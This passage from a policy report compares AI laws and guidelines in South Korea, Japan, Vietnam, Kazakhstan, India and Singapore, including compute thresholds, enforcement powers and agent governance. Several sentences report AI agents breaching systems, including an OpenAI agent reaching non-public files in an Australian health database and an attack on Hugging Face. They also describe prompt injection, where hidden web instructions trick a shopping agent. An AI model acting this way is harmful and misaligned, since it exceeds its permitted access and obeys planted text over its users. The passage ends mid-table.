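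The same caution applies to laws that resemble the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a government has followed the EU or responded to the same problem. A shared feature that few legislators would think of independently, such as the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, would be better evidence of EU influence than a general division of AI systems into high and low risk. Even then, the government might have decided to regulate for its own reasons and taken only the wording from the European text.

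## Countries with general AI laws: South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

A general AI law is a single statute that covers AI across the whole economy, as the EU's AI Act does. South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have adopted one since December 2024. South Korea's law imposes safety duties on developers of very large models, which it identifies by their training compute. Japan's law contains no penalties. Vietnam and Kazakhstan classify AI systems by the harm they could cause.

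### South Korea's duties for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree, the government regulation that supplies the Act's details. The Act's stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

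Article 32 contains the duties for frontier developers. A company has to find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The decree limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

- the system's cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations;
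- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it is likely to have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The ministry chose 10²⁶ partly because the United States had used that figure. The extra conditions make the Korean test narrower than the American or European one. The EU presumes systemic risk above its threshold and can also designate smaller models. In South Korea, a company whose system exceeds the threshold could still argue that the system is unlikely to have such broad effects, and no model below the threshold can meet the test.

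The hypothetical company has all the EU's systemic-risk duties for the smaller of its two models, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but none under Article 32. The larger model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, meets the article's first condition and presumably the second, so any dispute would be about the third. The small model distilled from the larger one would fall outside Article 32, however capable it was.

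A draft notice from the ministry, as summarised by the law firm Baker Botts, would require a company to send its first report three months after confirmation that the duties apply, and further reports every year. The company would have one month to report a material change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident. Draft guidelines offered several ways to measure compute, including a theoretical estimate.

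*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials described these duties as a world-first legislative step. That description is accurate only for national laws, because the EU's duties for frontier developers had applied since August 2025 and California's had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's.

It is uncertain whether the duties apply to anyone. In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model met the compute standard, though it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok-3 exceeded 10²⁶, but xAI had not published a figure, and the ministry may not have accepted an outside estimate. Frontier developers have trained many larger models since then, so some have very probably passed 10²⁶, but the ministry doesn't appear to have announced that any model meets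 all three conditions.

### Duties for high-impact uses

Most companies in South Korea are more likely to come under the rules for "high-impact" AI, which depend on how people use a system, not on its size. The Act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring and lending decisions, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

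Before offering a product, a company must check whether the product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if unsure. If it is, the company needs plans for managing risks and explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, and people who supervise the system. It must keep records of these measures for five years and publish the main points, leaving out trade secrets (Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026)). It must also try to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way, which gives companies a commercial reason to do the assessment properly.

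One product can come under both sets of rules. A hospital system running on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could be "high-impact" because of its use and "high-performance" because of the computation used to train the model. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes this overlap as confusing. But the obligations have different purposes. The hospital's supplier must ensure that staff supervise the system's recommendations, while Article 32 covers dangers that the model could pose in any setting.

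The Act also has transparency rules that require companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. Deepfakes must carry a clearly recognisable label. These rules apply to ordinary chatbots and image generators, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000. California's maximum for a single violation is roughly 45 times as high, and the EU could fine the hypothetical company €600 million.

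If a company breaks Article 32, for example by not assessing a frontier model's risks, the minister must first investigate and order it to suspend or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The minister can fine a company without first issuing an order if it fails to tell users they are dealing with generative AI, or if it is a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative in Korea.

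The minister's power to order a developer to suspend a violation is the closest the Act comes to a power to stop a model. If a developer had never assessed its model's risks, the minister could presumably order it to stop offering the model in Korea until it had. It is less clear whether the minister could stop a model whose developer had assessed the risks, reported them and decided to accept some of them. The only penalty for disobeying a valid order would be a small fine, though a large company might obey to protect its reputation and its dealings with the Korean government.

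The Act applies to foreign developers even if they have no office in Korea. Such a company needs a local representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $740 million), if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or if they averaged more than a million Korean users a day. The representative handles the safety reports under Article 32. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance before they launch a product there.

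For now the ministry isn't using most of these powers. It has announced a grace period until at least January 2027, during which it will not impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Companies' legal duties still apply during this time.

### Criticism and amendments in South Korea

When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while businesses said it would harm Korea's competitiveness in AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The civil society groups objected that the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow and that penalties would come too late.

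The ministry made few changes to the draft decree for either side. It rejected calls to suspend the duties, but promised to enforce them flexibly and pause fines (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Businesses gained more from this compromise than the critics did, because the duties stayed in law but the ministry postponed the fines that would have made companies take them seriously.

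Some objections concerned the Act's support for industry. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, recommended removing the fixed research priorities and the preference for small companies, arguing that large firms also need help to pay for expensive research and to expand abroad.

The government has also been criticized for spending too little on preventing harm from AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* reported that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed harms from AI, and that they received 1.4 billion won out of 9.9 trillion. A science ministry official said that the proposed 2027 budget included one project on AI's adverse effects, and more if projects on safety and reliability counted. Counting those is reasonable, because making AI reliable also prevents harm.

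Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon explained these priorities in September, when American executives were calling for slower progress. "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development," he wrote, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He thought a country still catching up could not adjust its pace the way a leading country could. He added that work on safety and trust should advance alongside the technology.

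The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June gave the government another reason to develop Korean AI. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential AI strategy committee day to day, warned in August that such controls could return at any time and that Korea had to keep building its own AI (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The government supplies chips and data to four teams that are developing Korean foundation models, and eliminates teams in contests every six months until 2027. All four teams' models from early 2026 appear on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). Being listed is a mark of quality, but it doesn't mean that any of the models was trained with close to 10²⁶ operations.

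South Korea's National Assembly amended the AI Basic Act at the end of December 2025, before it took effect. Some changes took effect with the Act in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. They enlarged the AI strategy committee, defined training data and gave universities and companies a legal basis for AI research institutes. Policymakers must consult groups that have trouble using AI, and in the decree the government added farmers, job seekers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, among others, to those groups (Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026)). As the law firms describe them, these amendments do not change the duties for very large models.

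Members of the Assembly have since introduced nine amendment bills, all between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The most relevant to those models, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Others would ease the rules, for example by exempting simple image editing from the labelling duty.

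The strategy committee tried to bring order to this activity on 6 November. Members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. The committee said ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made exceptions for defence, which the Basic Act doesn't cover, and for cases where AI misuse actually threatens people's lives or rights and existing law can't deal with it. Kim Sung-won's bill amends the Basic Act, as the committee prefers, but it would also add to the state's control over developers. To win the government's support, he would probably have to show that the danger was already real.

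### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. It contains no compute threshold, risk classes or fines. The official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, gives the aim of making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI" while reducing risks. In early 2024, however, the government had signalled that it preferred strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

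Under Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), an AI strategic headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet drafts a national AI plan. The cabinet adopts the plan and the prime minister publishes it. Under Article 13, the government also writes guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. It can revise these guidelines without a new law from the Diet, Japan's parliament.

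Under Article 7, businesses should "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The duty to cooperate applies to companies that develop AI products as well as those that use them. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in the Diet made clear that it should also apply to foreign companies.

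Under Article 16 of the Act, Japan's government gathers information, analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". If a developer's AI agents broke into a Japanese hospital's systems, for example, officials could write new guidelines for the industry, ask the company what had happened and advise it to tighten its controls, but they couldn't fine it under the Act for refusing to answer.

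Publicity is the government's main remaining way to put pressure on companies. The Act doesn't expressly let officials name a company that ignores advice, but it lets them give information to businesses and "other people", which may allow them to publish an inquiry's findings. Japanese ministries have long relied on non-binding guidance, and companies often follow it because they have to deal with the same officials on other matters. A foreign developer with few such dealings has less reason to follow it. Laws on crime, personal data and copyright still carry their own penalties.

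Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, publishes guides on testing AI systems. It could help officials write the guidelines and understand what companies tell them. But the Act doesn't mention the institute or give it a right to examine models, so it can test only what developers agree to show it.

Japan's voluntary approach could fail if companies give insufficient answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did to the European Commission. The Commission could then send formal requests backed by fines, but Japan's Act doesn't give its government that power. The government could only ask again or ask the Diet to change the law. The Act requires the government to review how well the law is working, in light of developments abroad, and to take any necessary measures, so Japan could add binding duties later if voluntary cooperation failed.

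The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls the law "innovation-first". The description is fair, since the same article of the law asks companies to use more AI and tells them to cooperate with the government. The law also has a safety advantage, because companies may speak more openly to officials who can't fine them. But it won't be clear whether that openness is worth more than legal powers until a developer has something serious to hide.

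### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour (Viet Nam News, *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Near-unanimous votes are normal in a one-party state, so the margin is weak evidence of domestic opinion. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced the AI provisions in a recent law on the digital technology industry.

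Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says Vietnam's AI law takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act. Article 9 divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The law also prohibits certain acts, such as falsifying the labels and warnings it requires. According to VietnamPlus, providers classify their own systems before deployment. Nguyen Manh Hung, the science minister, said the principle behind the law was that AI should support people, who must remain responsible for critical social matters.

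Vietnam's law seems to apply to frontier developers mainly through their products. Its scope includes research and development, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation. But its risk classes rank systems by the harm they could cause, not models by their training compute. If OpenAI offers a chatbot in Vietnam, it has to classify the chatbot, and the class could be low even if the underlying model is one of the most capable in the world. The EU would apply its systemic-risk rules to that model whatever the product's risk class.

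Kazakhstan's president signed a law on AI on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026 (EY, 2025). The law also has three risk levels. The riskiest systems, those in government bodies and critical sectors, must meet the same cybersecurity requirements as state systems (Mammadov, 2026, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*). The law prohibits using AI to manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities, discriminate against them or recognise their emotions without consent. Several of these bans resemble those in the EU's AI Act, although the EU's restrictions on emotion recognition depend on where it is used, chiefly workplaces and schools, rather than on consent.

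Kazakhstan also has a rule on training data that resembles the European one. Developers may train models on copyrighted works unless the author or rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form, according to Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*. The rule protects authors and does not address dangerous capabilities.

The most serious criticism is that Kazakhstan copied the risk classes without the definitions needed to apply them. Khamidullina points out in a legal guide to the country that the law doesn't define who counts as the developer, distributor or integrator of an AI system. If a bank in Almaty uses a product that a local firm has built on an OpenAI model, and the product causes harm, it is hard to tell which of the three is responsible. The EU's AI Act gives each of these companies a defined role. Until Kazakhstan does the same, its law can hardly impose clear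 duties on the developer of a frontier model.

The ministry responsible for the law says it balances innovation, citizens' rights and the growth of the digital economy. The law also sets up a national AI platform where developers can build, train and test models for a limited period (Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*).

### Whether a general AI law follows Europe

| | Binding duties on model developers | Power to stop a model | Promotion of domestic industry |
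|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Safety duties for systems that reach 10²⁶ operations and meet two other conditions | Minister can order a company to suspend or correct a violation | State chips and data for Korean models; support for start-ups, data centres and research |
| Japan | Duty to cooperate with government measures, without a penalty | None in the Act | Main purpose of the Act |
| Vietnam | Duties mainly for providers of AI systems, according to risk class | Bans on certain acts, not aimed at frontier models | Aims to increase technological self-reliance |
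| Kazakhstan | Unclear, because the law doesn't define a developer | Bans on certain uses, not aimed at frontier models | National platform for building and training models |

The four laws are most alike in promoting domestic AI. The official English edition of South Korea's Act (KLRI, 2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on technology and industry and 10 in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. The EU uses the AI Act to regulate and supports industry mostly through separate programmes, such as InvestAI.

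Vietnam's general AI law follows the European Union's, at least for AI products. Japan's Act has none of the features that distinguish the European one, and Japan evidently passed it to promote AI.

South Korea's list of high-impact areas resembles the EU's high-risk uses, and both require foreign companies to appoint local representatives. But South Korea bans no AI practices, its fines are far smaller than the EU's, and its compute threshold follows the US example rather than the EU's. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Act as a mixture of the European and American models that leans towards promoting industry.

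In The Asia Business Daily's interview *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee, one of the law's sponsors, said Korea was about three years behind and needed a law positioned between Europe and the United States. She proposed the term "high-impact" instead of the EU's "high-risk" to include people affected by a system they never use, such as a celebrity whose voice a company has used to train a model.

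South Korea may still move closer to the EU on frontier models. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate dangerous models, much as the European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold. But he and his colleagues justify the bill by citing new threats to national security and public safety, so European rules may not have influenced it.

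## Countries that rely on guidelines and testing: India and Singapore

India and Singapore have no general AI law. Their governments publish voluntary guidelines for companies, apply older laws when AI causes harm, and ask foreign developers for information about their models. After the incidents of summer 2026, India's government said it would write an AI law, and Singapore's began studying stricter safeguards for high-risk uses.

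### India's guidelines of November 2025

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the technical university IIT Madras, wrote them after the ministry received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a report on AI in finance written for India's central bank. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable systems; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

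Most governments would accept six of these principles. "Innovation over restraint" is more distinctive, and means that regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. The committee advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and to prioritise "real and present harm". That approach works well for deepfakes, which already have victims, but badly for a model that might one day help someone attack a power grid, because regulators would need to act before the attack.

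The committee listed loss of control among six categories of risk and recommended that people review an AI system's output at critical decision points. Where systems act too fast for that, as in automated share trading, it suggested automatic circuit breakers. But it described India's general approach as regulating the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Under this approach, the central bank would supervise a bank that used a frontier model, while the model's developer would be subject only to general law and its own voluntary commitments.

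The guidelines assign roles to three bodies. An AI Governance Group of officials and regulators, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up, would test AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes.

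None of these bodies could fine a developer or stop a release, because enforcement stays with each sector's regulators. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that the guidelines create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. In 2026 the ministry formed a coordinating body with much the same job, the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*.

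### Why India chose not to pass a statute

The committee's main reason was that existing laws cover many of the harms AI can cause. Prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person. The data protection act applies to developers who train models on personal data without consent.

The committee also wanted to gather evidence before making rules, so it proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report to it without fear of penalties, and later laws would be based on harm found in India. Finally, the committee worried about burdening a young industry. It rejected a separate law only "at this stage", and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks.

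Ravindran's committee acknowledged gaps in the existing laws. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" so broadly that cyber cafés qualify, but it is unclear how the definition applies to a system that generates its own content. India's law against prenatal sex selection may also need changes now that AI can read scans. The committee would fix such problems one at a time, by amendment. These examples all concern how people use AI, and fixing them would not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or protect model weights, which are central duties in the European and Californian rules.

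*India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) described the plan as largely industry self-regulation, with little on accountability or liability. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, had similarly spoken of a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The committee wanted a company's liability to depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it had taken, but left the details for later.

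### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, and a later count by Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* put the total at 91. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it, as did China. Agreement was easier because the text contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out.

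The main theme of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) was access to AI. It states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The signatories also wanted all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Secure and trusted systems were one of seven areas for cooperation, along with others such as economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources (Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

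The summit produced very little on frontier risk. The Indian government announced two voluntary commitments by AI companies, including developers of frontier models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called them safety commitments. In one, the companies promised to generate evidence for policymakers on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Such evidence could help a government plan for changes in work, but it wouldn't show whether a model could break into a hospital's network.

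On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies whose members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Because India imports its advanced chips, membership could matter more to it than a declaration in favour of access.

### India's change of position after the summer

As late as December 2025, Krishnan said the government was not planning an AI law. On 8 October 2026 his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. He was speaking at the launch of a World Bank report that advised poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan said at the launch that times had changed since the Bank wrote the report and that people now described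 the existential risks "far more explicitly".

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold", that control over agents and models had to stay in human hands, and that there must be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). He didn't say who would stop them. His emphasis on agents suggests that the summer's incidents influenced him. He also said that India still leaned towards innovation, and criticised Europe for trying to "swat" every new technology early.

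Officials have since given reporters different accounts of what the law might contain. In late October, some described a separate regime for frontier models. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reported that developers might have to test a powerful model in a sandbox (a closed environment) before releasing it, and might have to restrict some functions or users. A week later, an official at the ministry (MeitY) argued for leaving more to sector regulators. "If MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone," the official said in Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*.

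The timetable is just as uncertain. On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that the draft law was in its final stages, that the consultation paper could appear in December and that a bill might reach parliament in the budget session in early 2027. Eight days later, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported officials as saying that the paper was still being vetted internally and would then go to other ministries and the public. The government would start drafting legislation only after that. If the second account is right, a bill in the budget session looks ambitious.

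The officials in that later report wanted to use existing laws where possible and add a liability framework and testing standards. They also said the government was considering an AI safety institute, although the 2025 guidelines had described one as already established. India may be planning a stronger institute, but the remark is no evidence that the present one has done much testing of frontier models.

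Meanwhile, the telecoms regulator has acted alone, publishing draft guidelines on 30 October that would make telecom companies responsible for any AI they use, including systems they buy from others. Companies would have to list their AI systems, classify each as high, medium or low risk and assess it before use (Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026)). They would also have to report serious failures to the regulator. The draft keeps the sector-by-sector approach of 2025 but adds stricter duties, and it still regulates the companies that use a model instead of its developer.

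### Whether frontier rules serve countries without frontier models

India is cautious about frontier rules partly because it is concerned about who would benefit from them. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, own the most capable models, and the governments that host those companies have the most influence over any rules. These companies built their early models without having to meet testing and security requirements. If requirements designed for them became a condition of building large models anywhere, a country that started later would have to pay for compliance from a much smaller budget. The rules would also not help Indian start-ups that can't afford chips or farmers whose languages the models handle badly.

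This explains why the committee put chips and data first among its recommendations. In his foreword to the guidelines, Krishnan called the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few global players a "critical challenge". The government offers developers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. According to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, Krishnan also warns that foreign proprietary models can carry Indian data abroad, and says India needs "strategic autonomy". The US order that cut off Anthropic's models in June made this dependence on foreign models easier to see.

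India has made a similar argument about nuclear weapons for decades. It refuses to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty favours the states that already had nuclear weapons. Vaishnaw nevertheless named the nuclear industry as the template for global AI rules, since countries had agreed on its principles together. He expects India to help write the AI rules as one of the world's top three or four AI ecosystems. His position fits India's history better if India's objection is to rules that other countries write without it.

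Whether frontier rules hold back latecomers depends on where the threshold is set. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up with government support, has built a model with 105 billion parameters and is working towards one with a trillion (Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). Even if the smaller model used all its parameters for every token, Sarvam would have to train it on about 16 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and on about 160 trillion to reach California's 10²⁶. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters would pass the EU threshold after fewer than 2 trillion tokens, although models that large usually use only some of them at a time. A high threshold would therefore have little effect on India now, but could affect its developers within a few years.

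The reply to the access argument is that a country can be harmed by a model it didn't build and may not use. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health database in June (The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). The agent reached non-public files, including statistics on medical spending. India's digital identity and payment systems are far larger, so a similar attack there could do much more damage.

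Both arguments can be right, since a government can demand chips for its own developers and still want OpenAI to test its agents properly. The access argument is a convincing objection to rules that ration models by country, or that impose the same costs on a start-up as on a company with billions in revenue. It is a much weaker objection to safety duties for the few largest developers, because those duties also protect people in countries without frontier models.

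### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore began publishing frameworks for responsible AI before ChatGPT was released. They come with testing tools, including AI Verify, a software toolkit for companies in any sector, and Veritas, for financial firms. Ravindran's committee, which surveyed other countries' rules, said organisations can use these tools to evaluate fairness and transparency in real use.

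Suppose a Singapore bank uses a model to screen loan applications. It runs the tests on its own system, and might compare how often the model wrongly rejects men and women. It also checks whether its staff can explain and overrule the model's decisions. Because the scheme is voluntary, the bank could share the results with a business partner or its customers, but it doesn't have to publish them or send them to the government.

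If the model does badly, the framework imposes no fine or ban, and the bank's managers decide whether to repair it, replace it or use it anyway. Using it anyway would be risky because other laws still apply, and a record of a failed test would look bad in court if a rejected applicant sued. The tests therefore work best for companies that want to know about their faults or have customers who ask for proof, and have little effect on companies that would rather not know.

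These tools also test for different risks from the ones frontier rules cover. For example, a test of fairness in lending doesn't measure whether the underlying model could write code for a cyberattack.

### The 2026 framework for AI agents

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's announcement. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote it, updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents and sets out its four parts:

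- assess the risks in advance and set bounds on them;
- make people meaningfully accountable for what the agent does;
- put technical controls and processes in place;
- enable the agent's users to act responsibly.

Teo has used a shopping agent to illustrate the danger. A malicious website could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into buying things its owner doesn't want or revealing personal information. A retailer that followed the framework would limit which accounts and tools the agent could use and make it ask a person before a large purchase. It would also test the agent before launch, for example on web pages with hidden instructions, and monitor its actions afterwards. Teo said in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* that safeguards and human oversight should be stronger for actions with a bigger potential impact.

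Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to companies that buy agents as well as those that build them. For example, a retailer that gave an agent unlimited access to customers' accounts would struggle to blame the agent's maker for any resulting harm.

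The framework is useful for the ordinary accidents businesses are likely to have, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no business in Singapore had any say over what OpenAI's agents could do during a test.

The government is now considering going beyond voluntary measures. On 6 October Teo told parliament that the government was studying new safeguards for AI in essential services and other high-risk uses. Companies might have to test these systems more thoroughly and give outsiders proof that their safeguards work. Regulators might also limit how companies deploy AI and supervise them more closely (CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

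### Why Singapore backs mandatory testing abroad

Two weeks before Teo's reply, Singapore had joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for measures that included mandatory testing of AI systems before deployment. But she told parliament that Singapore doesn't require frontier developers to give it access to their models. She wrote that access alone "does not necessarily give a complete picture of the risks" and that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less.

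The two positions are consistent if Singapore thinks it is too small to impose the rule alone. It has about 6 million people, so a developer that disliked a Singaporean test could leave the market and lose little. The developer would lose far more by leaving every country that had adopted a common test. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave a related reason for joining the call, saying that the risks cross borders and "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

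Singapore also can't examine every frontier model by itself. Teo says it has to work with developers, researchers and outside testers in other countries to pool expertise and compare findings. In September she suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, in which layers of safeguards and standards give people the confidence to use the technology (Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison suits a small country like Singapore, which depends on aircraft that other countries build and certify and benefits from aviation standards it could never have imposed alone.

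Some of her objections to a national requirement also apply to an international one. If access to a model gives testers an incomplete picture in Singapore, it does so anywhere, so an international test would also need companies to share what they know. Companies might become more guarded under a binding rule, though they would have fewer places to go to avoid it. And the call gives Singapore no new power over American developers while the United States stays outside it.

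### What happens if a foreign developer refuses

India and Singapore avoid a general statute for different reasons. India wants its people and companies to have access to AI and to build it, so it spends public money on chips and models and worries about rules that might slow them. Singapore wants customers to trust the AI that businesses already use, so it invests in tests and standards that other countries might share. India did not join the more than 20 countries that called in September for binding safety measures on frontier AI (Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*), although Vaishnaw said a month later that any rules had to be "globally aligned". Neither country's approach helps much if a foreign developer won't cooperate.

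If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chennai hospital's computers, India's guidelines would give the AI Safety Institute no right to see the company's records or test the model without the company's consent. Prosecutors could open a case for computer crime, but most of the evidence and witnesses would be in the United States.

India could threaten to block the company's products. It has blocked foreign apps on security grounds before, including TikTok in 2020, and few companies want to lose a market that large. But blocking a chatbot wouldn't help officials find out what had gone wrong with the model, and it wouldn't stop an agent that attacked from abroad. It would also take the product away from Indian businesses, a serious drawback for a government whose main aim is access.

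If the hospital were in Singapore, the government would have less to threaten the company with. Teo's policy depends on good relations with the laboratories and has no obvious next step if those relations fail. When the MP Alex Yam asked whether frontier developers had to notify the authorities promptly of cyber incidents, neither minister cited such a duty in the replies reported in The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy in the debate, said that "the onus is on Singapore and our organisations" to protect themselves. He added that the government would "certainly welcome" developers taking responsibility for harm and putting it right, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*.

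Both governments can put pressure on a developer through its local customers. Under the draft Indian telecoms rules, a phone company would be responsible for a foreign model it used, so it would have good reason to demand test results and timely warnings in its contract. Singapore has strengthened cybersecurity requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, who could make similar demands of their suppliers. To win the sale, a developer might agree to disclose information that it would refuse to give a ministry.

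This pressure doesn't affect prototypes that a laboratory never sells. It is also weak against open-weight models, which people can download and run without a contract with the developer. Sarvam already offers customers in India several Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi. If one of them proved dangerous, Indian officials could deal with Sarvam, but they couldn't make the Chinese developer explain how it trained or tested the model.

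## Computing power, trade and unfinished laws: the Gulf, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want large numbers of American chips and accept American conditions to get them. Brazil wants to regulate AI systems, most of which come from abroad, but its Congress still hasn't finished a general AI law it has been working on since 2023. Kenya and South Africa have strategies and policy papers but lack much of the computing power, staff and money needed to carry them out.

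In all five countries, the binding rules that affect AI are mostly about personal data. The table lists the main ones beside the documents that don't have the force of law.

| | Law in force | Policy or draft |
|---|---|---|
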